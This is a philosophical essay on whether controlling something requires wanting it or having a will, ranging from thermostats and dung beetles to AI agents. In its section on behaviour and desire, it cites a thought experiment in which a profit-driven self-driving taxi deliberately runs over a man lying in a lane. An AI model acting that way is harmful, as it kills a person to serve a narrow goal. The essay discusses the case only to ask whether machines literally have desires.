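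Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a house that is always at 40°F has zero entropy but is too cold for its occupants. A commenter raised this objection with Alfred Harwood, who had extended the theorem to regulators that receive information about only part of the system. Harwood answered that a narrow spread is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C while the room varied between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep the room close to 25°C.

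Wentworth's repair gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, a caretaker might read a weather forecast at night and leave a note for the morning shift. The shift learns only in the morning whether the hall is hosting a dance, an exam or a flower show, each of which calls for a different response to the weather. The note must be as short as possible while still letting the shift make the best decision the forecast allows. If the possible events are varied enough, the note must record how likely each kind of weather is, because any difference in those probabilities could change the best decision for some event. It needn't record anything else from the forecast.

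For the argument to apply, the decisions must be optimal, the information must arrive in stages, storing it must use up resources, and the later information must be able to present enough different problems that every difference in the probabilities matters. A thermostat fails most of these conditions because it acts immediately on its latest reading and has only one problem to solve.

Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, kept entropy as the measure and dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. A good regulator then acts as if it had first worked out the probabilities of the system's possible states and based its action only on them. The "as if" is essential because, as Harwood stresses, the result is about behaviour and doesn't establish what is inside the regulator.

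A different approach is to ask when an observer can *treat* a regulator as having a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that the answer is always. They take a regulator and its environment together and pick out a set of "good" combined states. The regulator is good if, from some starting states, the pair stays in the good set forever. The observer can then read beliefs into it. For each internal state x of the regulator, let

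ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

where y is a state of the environment and R is now a collection of good combined states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. When the regulator is in state x, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is somewhere in ψ(x). Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs will update consistently as new readings come in, allowing for some forgetting.

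Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which is a good regulator by their definition because it holds a door open. Under the theorem, the doorstop therefore has a belief. Since it has only one internal state, that belief never changes, unlike the beliefs of a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and doubt that we should take it seriously. They also say that the beliefs and goals belong as much to the observer as to the system. A marble in a bowl seems to meet their definition as easily as the doorstop does, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a controller from a self-stable system.

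Virgo and colleagues see a possible link to work by Richens and colleagues, also from 2025, on extracting world models from agents trained on many tasks. Such agents are closer than a thermostat to the caretaker's situation, in which a model is useful. But even there, a model stores information about how things are, and one could have an excellent model of a house without caring how warm it was.

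### Whether feedback amounts to purpose

Philosophers criticised the 1943 definition of purpose. Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that it covers too much. The phrase "may be interpreted as directed to a goal" does invite the objection, since a determined interpreter can find a goal in almost anything, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague. Their other conditions rule out more cases. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back with energy from the push, so its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose does not arise.

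However, requiring active behaviour would presumably exclude the float valve in a cistern, which draws on the water pressure. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the soaring flight of a bird as passive because the bird similarly draws on the energy of the air. Kennaway's list is better here because it includes the float valve but excludes the marble, which has no sensor and no reference value.

The philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that any condition of this sort can succeed. He attacks theories on which a system has a goal if it can reach some state from many starting points and returns there after disturbances. The marble in the bowl does both. *Goal-directed systems and the good* considers the repairs that defenders might try. If they require several independent forces to restore the system, Bedau puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back.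 If they require a complicated link between disturbance and correction, he hangs the pendulum from a balloon by a rubber band, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and ties the temperature to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. In each case the pendulum meets the new requirement but still has no goal.

Bedau thinks the pendulum has no goal because its motion has no value for anyone. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine is good for the people who use it. If a creature had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's motion would help the creature and be part of something with a goal, though the physics would be the same.

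Bedau's pendulums are convincing counterexamples to the theories he discusses. But they don't count against Kennaway's definition, because none of them has a reference value that anyone could reset or a sensor whose reading the system compares with that value. Benefit also seems the wrong test for regulation. Suppose a family moves out and forgets to turn off the heating. The thermostat may now benefit nobody, and on Bedau's view it might no longer have a goal, but it still keeps the empty house at 65°F.

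The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1953 that a servomechanism, a machine that corrects itself by feedback, serves a purpose but has none of its own. This seems right about the torpedo, whose target matters to the crew that fired it. Joslyn nearly concedes the point when he attributes the thermostat's goals to its designers. The torpedo and the gun both serve somebody's purpose, but if the target turns, feedback lets the torpedo turn after it, and the bullet can't. Feedback doesn't make the purpose the torpedo's own, so someone can call the torpedo a controller and still accept Jonas's argument.

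### What a timer controls

If a timer replaced the thermostat and ran the furnace for 26 minutes of every hour, the house would average about 35°F warmer than the air outside, whatever the outdoor temperature. It would still average about 65°F when it was 30°F outside, but it would fall to about 45°F at 10°F outside and rise to about 85°F at 50°F. A 40-degree range outdoors would produce a 40-degree range indoors, as requisite variety predicts for a device with only one response.

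So the timer doesn't control the temperature. It does control the furnace in Joslyn's broad sense, since it decides when the gas valve opens.

A harder case is a controller with a thermometer on the outside wall and none indoors. It runs the furnace longer on colder days, using a formula worked out for the house. This is still open-loop control, and it fails Kennaway's requirement of a means of sensing the variable, which here is the room's temperature. Yet if the formula is good, the room stays at 65°F week after week.

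Conant and Ashby would rank this device above the thermostat. A thermostat can correct an error only after it occurs, so it can never remove all the variation. A regulator that senses the cause of the disturbance can, in principle, act before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

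Joslyn replies that the phrase "in principle" hides the difficulty. The device has to anticipate every disturbance and compensate for it exactly, and any error it leaves can grow unnoticed. If an open window doubles the rate at which the house loses heat, the controller with the outdoor thermometer keeps running the furnace as before, and at 30°F outside the room drops to about 47°F. A thermostat would run the furnace seven-eighths of the time and hold 65°F, without any information about the window. The outdoor device seems to regulate the room only against the weather.

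The timer alone doesn't correct even for the weather, but it can be part of a system that does. A woman who comes home to a cold house and sets the timer to run the heating ten more minutes each hour has sensed the temperature, compared it with what she wants, and acted. If she checks the temperature and adjusts the timer as needed every evening, she and the timer together regulate the temperature.

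## Whether a controller must want something

The woman who resets her timer wants to be warm, and nothing else in the heating system obviously wants anything. Some people think this is enough to show that the machinery controls nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. To control a thing is to be able to bring it into the state one wants.
2. Only what has a will wants anything.
3. A machine has no will.

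So a machine controls nothing.

The conclusion follows only if "want" and "will" keep the same meanings throughout. If having a will means having wants, premise 2 is trivially true, and premise 3 means that no machine wants anything, which is the point in dispute. If it means having free will or choosing one's own goals, premise 2 looks false, because a hungry dog wants food without having chosen that goal. Premise 3 is also disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) allows that some AI systems may have free will under one definition. But the first two premises have problems even if premise 3 is true.

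### Causing and controlling

Premise 1 helps separate controlling something from merely causing it. Daniel Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who fires a bullet causes its path but can't correct for a gust of wind or a target that steps aside once the bullet leaves the barrel, while someone flying a drone by radio can correct for both.

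Babcock and McShea make the same distinction with dice in *Agency as Internal Control*, drawing on Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984). In a deterministic world, the force and twist of the thrower's hand determine which numbers come up, but the thrower does not control the numbers.

The distinction between causing and controlling matters for people as well as for dice. If whatever caused our actions also controlled them, our upbringing, the weather and the state of the universe before we were born would all control us. Premise 1 rules this out, because the past doesn't want us to do anything.

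But wants explain very little in these examples. The dice thrower may badly want a double six, and the person with the gun wants to hit the target, but neither has a way to correct the result. The past doesn't either, since nothing in 1950 can respond to how somebody born that year turns out. Kennaway's definition, on which control means holding something near a reference value despite other influences, therefore gives the same answers without mentioning wants. The two definitions give different answers for the thermostat, which corrects the result but doesn't obviously want it, and we can't use examples about bullets and dice to decide which definition is right about that.

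A better reason to think a controller must want something is that control seems to need a standard of success. *The contours of control*, a philosophy paper, compares two darts players who both intend to hit the triple twenty. Bill, a professional, has more control than Torrey, who plays for fun, but we can say so only because we know what they are aiming at. If Bill had been trying to hit the bullseye, a dart in the triple twenty would have been a miss. According to the paper, intentions usually set such goals in people, but desires can too.

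But a thermostat also has a standard of success. If it is set to 65°F and the room is at 58°F, the room is too cold by that standard, regardless of what anyone wants.

*Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) explains a definition that helps clarify "able" in premise 1. Under this definition, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave in 1969, one automaton *can* put another into a certain state by a certain time if some sequence of its output signals would do so, even if it never sends them. The review's example is a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. If the robot reasoned that a deterministic device can do only what it is fated to do, it would never compare the two orders of painting. It should conclude that it can paint either first, and then choose the ceiling to avoid getting paint on its feet.

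By this definition, a thermostat with a big enough furnace can bring the room to 80°F by leaving the furnace on, and on a cold day it can let the room sink to 50°F by leaving the furnace off, but it does neither. Premise 1 therefore has to specify one of the states that the controller could bring about, and it does so with the phrase "the state one wants". In a thermostat, the reference value specifies that state. If somebody turns the dial to 62°F, the thermostat brings the room to 62°F. So premise 1 covers the thermostat only if having a reference value counts as a way of wanting.

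### Whether light controls a beetle

Babcock and McShea go further and define control without wants or reference values. Their main example is a dung beetle. After making a ball of dung, the beetle has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it, and it keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarized light in the sky. When researchers used small shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light directs the beetle, and they see no need to attribute desires or intentions to the light.

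Whether directing something counts as controlling it depends on the definition of control. Their definition, which Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in *Elbow Room*, is that one thing controls another exactly when a change in the first reliably shows up as a change in the second. Under this definition, the light has some control over the beetle's course. A thermostat controls a furnace, but so does the weather, since a cold night reliably makes the burner run longer. If control means only this, premise 1 is plainly false.

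That seems too easy, because it makes the thermostat no more of a controller than the weather. The light doesn't sense where the beetle is or change if the beetle strays. The beetle does all the sensing and correcting. Similarly, a sailor may steer by the Pole Star all night and get lost if clouds cover it, but few people would say the star controlled the boat.

The Skinnerian definition also leads Babcock and McShea to some odd conclusions. They hold that outside influences take control away from an organism, so a beetle with its eyes covered has more control over its movement than one that can see, although it wanders aimlessly. Likewise, a bacterium with no trail of food to follow has more agency than one following a trail, although it will starve. They embrace this result because many biological traits are most useful in moderation. Their view is consistent, but it treats control as freedom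 from outside influence, whereas premise 1 is about being able to get somewhere, which the beetle can no longer do with its eyes covered.

Another of their examples is a bigger problem for premise 1. A swimmer moves away from the shore, either because a rip current carries her or because she wants to escape noisy children. In the second case, they say, her wants control her movement. But a want doesn't want anything, so if wants control her swimming, something can control without wanting. A defender of premise 1 can answer that the swimmer does the controlling and that her wants are part of how she does it. This is the more natural way to talk, so the example doesn't refute the premise.

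### Wants as a way of predicting

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what it takes to want something. Dennett sets an undemanding standard in *True Believers* (1981), where a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of its material. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Most of us predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though we would need physics if it were filled with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it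 will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess program's moves. A typical position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. A player who knows no programming can predict that the computer won't take her knight, because it would then lose a rook that it wants to keep. If a system has wants whenever attributing them to it predicts its behavior well, the program has wants, and premise 2 is false for any kind of will that involves more than having wants.

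Dennett addresses the objection that the intentional stance works on everything with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. He supposes that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. But he rules the lectern out because the stance gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that it would do nothing, and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

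This reply invites another objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles would not need the intentional stance for people any more than engineers need it for thermostats. This raises the question of whether people would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares, but they would not see that many other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works doesn't depend on our choice.

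This is a good answer to the objection that wants exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show that being predictable in this way is the same as wanting. In earlier work, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett held that some computers are certainly intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have desires. By *True Believers*, he thought that being an intentional system was enough for having desires. Someone who thinks that wanting involves feeling something can accept the earlier claim, reject the later one and keep premise 2.

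### How little wanting a thermostat does

*The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses a rolling rock to show where behaviour starts to resemble wanting. An ordinary rock stops in the first ravine that catches it. If a rock kept changing course to avoid ravines and so reached the bottom of the mountain, we would begin to say it was behaving as if it wanted to be lower. A thermostat that heats a house below 70°F and cools it above 74°F does a little of this steering, so the page calls its behaviour "wantlike".

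According to the same page, the thermostat doesn't predict what its actions will lead to, search among possible actions, or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater without any sign of surprise.

Dennett also attributes very little wanting to a thermostat. For the sake of argument, he grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he says these have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. It also chooses and buys the boiler's fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to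 use for anything but keeping a room warm, and more reasonable to describe as having beliefs about heat and about this room. He doesn't identify a point at which real wanting begins, and his account doesn't require one.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that a plain thermostat should not count as wanting anything. Under his *unity condition*, we may explain behaviour by wants only when doing so brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so we need not mention a desire for food. Another animal responds to various smells and sounds by running, swimming or climbing. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, but each tends to get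 the animal food, which gives us a reason to say that it wants food.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett applies this reasoning to a thermostat that supposedly tries to keep a room close to 68°F. We can say instead that its switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F. We can explain both by one mechanism, without mentioning 68°F as a goal.

*If Anyone Builds It* retells an old story about digger wasps in which behaviour begins to depart from a fixed rule. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the check. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and checked again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. The first wasp's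 behaviour fits a fixed sequence of steps, but the second wasp's is harder to describe without mentioning the result, because she dropped a step that kept failing.

Bennett's test seems better than Dennett's at separating wants from convenient figures of speech. It also isn't biased against machines, since he says it concerns the complexity of behaviour, not the difference between animals and artifacts. Dennett's improved thermostat, which responds to both shivering people and fuel prices, would probably pass. So would a chess program, whose moves in thousands of positions have little in common except that they tend to help it win.

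### When the behaviour is the same

Some philosophers attribute desires to machines literally. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. Late one night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. They then describe a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and does the same thing for the same reason. In their view, "doesn't care about morality" is as literally true of the taxi as of the driver, since in both cases it means lacking a desire to do what is right.

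The comparison is weak evidence that machines have wants, because the description of the taxi already includes a goal and an inference about how to achieve it. But it clarifies the task of defending premise 2. If the driver wants profit and the taxi doesn't, they must differ in something other than what they do.

One possible difference is that nothing is at stake for the taxi. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, Dennett changed his mind late in his career, suggesting in 2017 that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring of their own. The abstract proposes that complex desires must likewise consist of simpler ones, and says that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, seems to lack this feature. If that is right, the program doesn't want to win, even if we can predict it well by assuming that it does.

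### Whether the wants are the designer's

Many people accept that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win, but say that the wants really belong to the people who built it. Jonas made a similar claim about servomechanisms.

The chess computer Deep Blue is a good test because its engineers wanted to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, become famous and win promotion at IBM. But If Anyone Builds It points out that Deep Blue, not its engineers, searched through possible chess moves, and that it wasn't trying to make anybody famous. If we attribute wants to the machine at all, they are about the chessboard, so they can't simply be the engineers' wants.

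Dennett's position is close to the objection. In an example Bennett discusses, Dennett describes a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa, but after years in a Panamanian bar, accepting a quarter is the mistake. The machine hasn't changed, and Dennett says its owners' wishes determine which coin it accepts by mistake. But he thinks animals' wants, including ours, derive in a similar way from what natural selection favoured. If derived wants weren't real wants, people wouldn't want anything either.

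Bennett argues that wants need not derive from anything. Whether a creature has a want depends on how it behaves, or would behave, across a range of environments. People explained one another's behaviour by wants for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection, so they can't have needed to know where the wants came from. The vending machine is a poor example because it does nothing to get coins and so has no goal to be mistaken about. Bennett thinks a thermostat at least has the bare skeleton of a want, since it does one thing as a means to another.

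The designer objection is also hard to combine with premise 1. Suppose only the designer of a thermostat wants anything. By premise 1, the thermostat doesn't control the temperature of the room, but neither does the designer, who may be dead and unable to bring the room into any state. The occupant could, but she may be asleep. Yet something is still holding the room at 65°F. Whether it matters to being *in control* that someone else chose that temperature is a separate question.

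### Which premise fails

If anything that steers toward a set value wants that value, premise 1 is acceptable as an account of regulation. But premise 2 is false, because the thermostat would want the room to be at 65°F without forming intentions, choosing goals or having free will. Someone could defend premise 2 by counting this kind of wanting as a will, but then the thermostat would have a will and premise 3 would be false.

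If wanting requires meeting Bennett's unity condition, the thermostat wants nothing. It still keeps the room at 65°F when the weather changes or somebody opens a window, so premise 1, that a controller must want something, is false of regulation. If a chess program meets the condition, premise 2, that wanting requires a will, is probably false too, unless wants of this kind are enough for a will.

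Premise 2 is most plausible if wanting requires feeling something or having something at stake, and "will" means only the capacity to want in this way. No existing machine is a clear counterexample. But premise 1 then rules out even more cases of regulation, including Dennett's improved thermostat unless the additions somehow made it care.

A defender can still keep premise 1 by denying that a thermostat controls anything. The word "control" can be used this way, and this use may suit some other kinds of control, such as guiding one's own actions. But the defender will then need another word for what a thermostat does and a timer doesn't, and machines that want nothing can do it.

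## Control over one's own actions

Someone who accepts that machines without wants can regulate things may still think that an agent needs some kind of will to control its own actions. Philosophers of action study this control, called guidance, to explain the difference between a person raising her arm and her arm simply going up.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person does something on purpose when the right mental states cause the movement. A woman flips a switch on purpose if she wants the room lit, believes that flipping the switch will light it, and flips it because of that want and belief. On this view, something without wants or beliefs does nothing on purpose.

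Davidson himself noticed that a want and a belief can cause a movement that the person doesn't make on purpose. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand goes slack and the man falls. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that control is missing in such cases. Philosophers have spent decades trying to specify the right kind of causal route from mind to movement, and he thinks they should give up and start from control instead.

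### Guidance by an agent or by a mechanism

Di Nucci takes the idea from Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Problem of Action* (1978). For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand. He begins with the wider class of purposive movements. A movement is purposive if something would adjust its course to counter interfering forces, and if those adjustments have a different explanation from the interference.

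An open window explains why a room gets cold, but we need the thermostat to explain why the furnace then comes on. So the heating behaves purposively by this definition. The riderless bicycle doesn't seem to, because the same weight and motion that make it lean further also turn its handlebars.

Frankfurt doesn't count every purposive movement as an action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate, but this movement is guided by a mechanism inside her body rather than by her. If she then reaches for a lamp and steers her hand around a glass, she is guiding the movement herself.

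Frankfurt thinks guidance in this sense doesn't take a sophisticated mind, because even spiders have it. A jumping spider guides its legs as it walks toward its prey, but not when they contract because it has touched something toxic. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. The contrast between acting and merely moving is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders don't form intentions or deliberate, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people either.

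A follower of Davidson can deny that the contrast is the same in people and spiders, and say that a woman who raises her arm to vote is doing something no spider does. The argument also does not show that guidance is possible without wants. A hungry spider may well want the fly, so guidance may still require a will in the weakest sense even if the argument succeeds.

Software can easily behave purposively, but it's harder to say whether it ever guides its behaviour as an agent. We can say that the mechanism that controls a person's pupils isn't the agent because there is also the person, whereas a thermostat consists only of its mechanism.

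Suppose an AI agent is looking for a cheap train ticket. If the network loses part of a web page, low-level software requests the missing part again, and the language model gets no sign of the problem. If the railway's website is down, the model reads the error message and tries another seller. The repeated request resembles the widening pupil, and the change of seller resembles the hand steering around the glass. But these resemblances don't show that the program is an agent, because Frankfurt's distinction assumes that we already know what the agent is.

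### Control without intervening

Frankfurt also describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and could do so more or less effectively.

Di Nucci explains why a theory of action needs this passive form of control. If controlling a movement always meant doing something to it, controlling would itself be an action, and defining action as controlled movement would be circular.

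The example also shows why we can't always recognise guidance by watching. A second car could coast down the same hill along the same line with its driver asleep. In a third, the driver could be alert and ready to intervene but unable to because the brakes and steering are broken. An autoscaler on a quiet night is like the first driver. It doesn't add or remove servers while traffic is steady, but it would respond to a spike. If the program had crashed an hour earlier, nobody would see a difference until traffic spiked.

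Di Nucci suggests treating readiness as a disposition. This could answer the objection that a deterministic program was never ready to do anything else because it could never have done anything else. A glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, and determinism doesn't make it any less fragile. In the same way, a program can be disposed to add servers when traffic rises even if traffic never rises.

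Not everyone accepts that guidance makes a movement an action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the versions of the theory that philosophers have built on Frankfurt's essay. It favours another of his claims, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently different. If so, a machine might make all the right adjustments and still not be acting.

### A car with two sets of controls

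John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish two kinds of control that a driver can have. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with a second set of controls for the instructor. She decides to turn right and steers the car that way. The instructor also wanted her to turn right, and if she had started to go any other way, he would have turned the car right himself.

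Sally has *guidance control* of the car because she is the one steering it. She lacks *regulative control*, which also requires the power to make the car go somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility.

They explain guidance control through *responsiveness to reasons*. Sally turned right to get to a pharmacy. We ask what she would have done, deciding in her ordinary way, if there had been a good reason not to turn, such as a sign saying that the pharmacy had closed. Deciding in that way, she must recognise such reasons in a regular, understandable pattern and act on at least some of them. She needn't act on all of them, since weak-willed people are often responsible for what they do. The test keeps Sally's way of deciding fixed and ignores the instructor, so she can pass even though the car would have gone right whatever she decided.

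The example resembles an argument that Frankfurt gave in 1969 to show that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this argument is incompatible with Frankfurt's own account of guidance. In Sally's case, the difficulty is that if a turn is her action only while she guides it, it stops being her action once the instructor takes over. So she could have avoided turning the car right herself, even though she couldn't have stopped it from turning right.

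Software can respond to some reasons. A navigation program changes its route when it receives news that a bridge is closed, but it responds to few kinds of reasons, and somebody had to list road closures among its inputs. A language-model agent can respond to many more. If the user mentions that the traveller is in a wheelchair, the agent may look for stations with lifts, though nobody programmed a rule about wheelchairs. We can test whether software responds to a reason by changing the facts and keeping the program the same.

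But Fischer and Ravizza require more. Because their subject is moral responsibility, some of the reasons must be moral. The decision-making must also be the agent's own, which roughly means that she has come to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. A language model can write a sentence accepting blame, but it has learned from many such sentences written by people, so this is weak evidence of how, or whether, it sees itself.

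### Succeeding again and again

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd treats control as something we can measure. In *The contours of control*, he describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the result he intended, but he had almost no control over it. If the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster, he would probably have missed.

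Shepherd's definition generalises from this. We take an intention and decide how closely the behaviour has to match it to count as a success. Then we consider a large, well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has that intention and tries to carry it out. The agent's degree of control is its success rate across the set.

Suppose Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is then 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must be to count as a success. Shepherd doubts that there is any precise fact about Bill's total control over his darts. The figures also depend on which circumstances we choose. Michael Jordan scored 38 points with the flu in the fifth game of the 1997 NBA Finals, which is stronger evidence of his control than 38 points on a good day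 would be.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) says that engineered systems can have control without being agents if we can model them as having goal-states and processes that drive them toward those goals. An agent's control has to serve a mental state that represents something as to be done, moves the agent toward doing it because of what the state represents, and belongs to the agent rather than to a sub-system. For example, the early visual system probably controls its own processing, but the person it belongs to does not control that processing.

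This account is the easiest to apply to software, because we can run a program many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a darts player. Suppose an AI agent's task is to buy the cheapest ticket before noon. It might succeed in 90 runs out of 100 when every website works normally, and in 35 when some sites have changed their layout. A fixed script that clicks the same places every time might also succeed in 90 runs on the normal sites, but in none on the changed ones. The runs on the changed sites would show that the agent has more control than the script.

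Even a perfect success rate would not show that the program has an intention. Shepherd's formula takes the intention as given and measures how well the agent carries it out. Someone who denies that software forms intentions can accept every figure and say that the figures describe an engineered system with a goal-state. On Shepherd's account, such a system can still have control.

### List's conditions for free will

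People sometimes say that machines can't control their actions because they have no will, meaning free will. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* gives us a way to examine this. He thinks that something has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from.
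- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not. List doesn't require the power to break the laws of nature or control over everything that shaped one's character, because judges don't ask whether a defendant had either.

His definitions of belief and desire are undemanding too. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to be achieved. Sceptics reply that a language model may have no stable beliefs or desires, since it can give inconsistent answers to different prompts and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce one as a by-product.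 He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units in language models that reliably tracked places and dates. This is some evidence that models have representations that play the part of beliefs, but not much evidence about desires.

The second condition seems to rule out any program that runs on deterministic hardware, because each state of the machine fixes the next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. For example, two slightly different patterns of electrical charge in a computer might both count as the program "considering two trains". From one pattern the program picks the early train, and from the other the late train. Each pattern settles the outcome, but the description "considering two trains" leaves both outcomes open. List thinks choices belong at this higher level, for people as well as machines.

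A critic can say that this only reflects what our description leaves out. The computer was in one pattern and not the other, so it was always going to pick the train it picked. List answers that our best explanations of agents are at the higher level, and that people's choices would be just as illusory if we counted possibilities neuron by neuron. This will satisfy people who already think that free will is compatible with determinism, a group that included almost 60 percent of respondents in a recent survey of professional philosophers.

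### Which states make the difference

List explains causal control with a committee vote. He intends to vote yes, and he raises his arm. For the intention to be the cause that makes the difference, two statements must be true:

1. Without the intention, he wouldn't have raised his arm.
2. With the same intention in other, similar circumstances, he would still have raised it.

The exact state of his brain usually fails the first test. If a few neurons had fired slightly differently, he would still have intended to vote yes, and his arm would still have gone up. So although his brain carries out the intention, the exact firing pattern is too specific for the arm's movement to depend on it. List also describes this in terms of *control variables*, quantities we can change to bring about systematic changes in something else. To keep his arm down, we would do better to give him an argument against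 the motion than to adjust his neurons.

The same test applies to an AI system. Suppose the ticket-buying agent chooses a refundable fare, and we think it did so because it represents the trip as one that may be cancelled. To check whether the choice depends on that representation, we can try to change it by telling the agent that the trip is certain, and see whether it stops paying extra for refunds. To check whether the representation still leads to the same choice when other things vary, we keep it fixed and change something else, such as the order of the fares on the page. If the agent simply buys whichever fare comes first, its representation of the trip makes no difference, and it lacks causal control over the purchase in List's sense. Passing both checks would support the explanation but not prove it, because telling the agent that the trip is certain also changes the words in its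 input, and those words might affect the purchase in some other way.

List's definition of free will makes it difficult to claim that control requires free will. Control is one of his three ingredients of free will, so we have to find out whether a system has control before we can say whether it has free will. Free will therefore can't be a prerequisite for control.

Free will and control may still go together. Anything with causal control in List's sense has intentional states, and he argues that explaining behaviour by such states already assumes that the agent has options. If so, whatever has causal control also meets List's other two conditions for free will. Someone could then infer that a machine without free will lacks control, but only after showing that the machine fails one of the conditions, which is the point in dispute. The argument would also cover only List's kind of control,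 since a thermostat controls a room's temperature without any intentional states affecting what it does.

List attributes free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation than not doing so. He excludes the thermostat and a simple chess computer. We can describe the chess computer as a rule that gives the next move for each board position, without mentioning choice or agency. He admits in a footnote that the chess case is arguable, because we may need the program's goal to write down the rule.

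Nozick's objection about the Martians applies to this standard too, since engineers who found a simple mechanical description of an AI system would no longer need to treat it as choosing. List can answer that the need to explain a system's behavior as choice is only evidence of agency and doesn't make the system an agent. The engineers would then have discovered that it never was one. This answer is consistent, but it means we might attribute free will to a machine today only because we don't yet understand it well enough.

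Another objection is that AI systems usually act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes this as a reason to see their agency as part of a collaboration that people start and supervise. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is sometimes dormant, and says the system can still meet his conditions for free will while it is active. Those conditions don't include consciousness, and he doesn't think that having free will is enough to make something morally responsible. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will by his definition, but they mostly lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

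### Whether any AI system has free will now

List describes what free will in a machine would require but doesn't claim that any current system has it. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses the same three conditions to argue that a language model combined with memory, planning and a way to carry out its plans already has "functional free will". He means roughly that we have to assume it has free will to understand and predict what it does.

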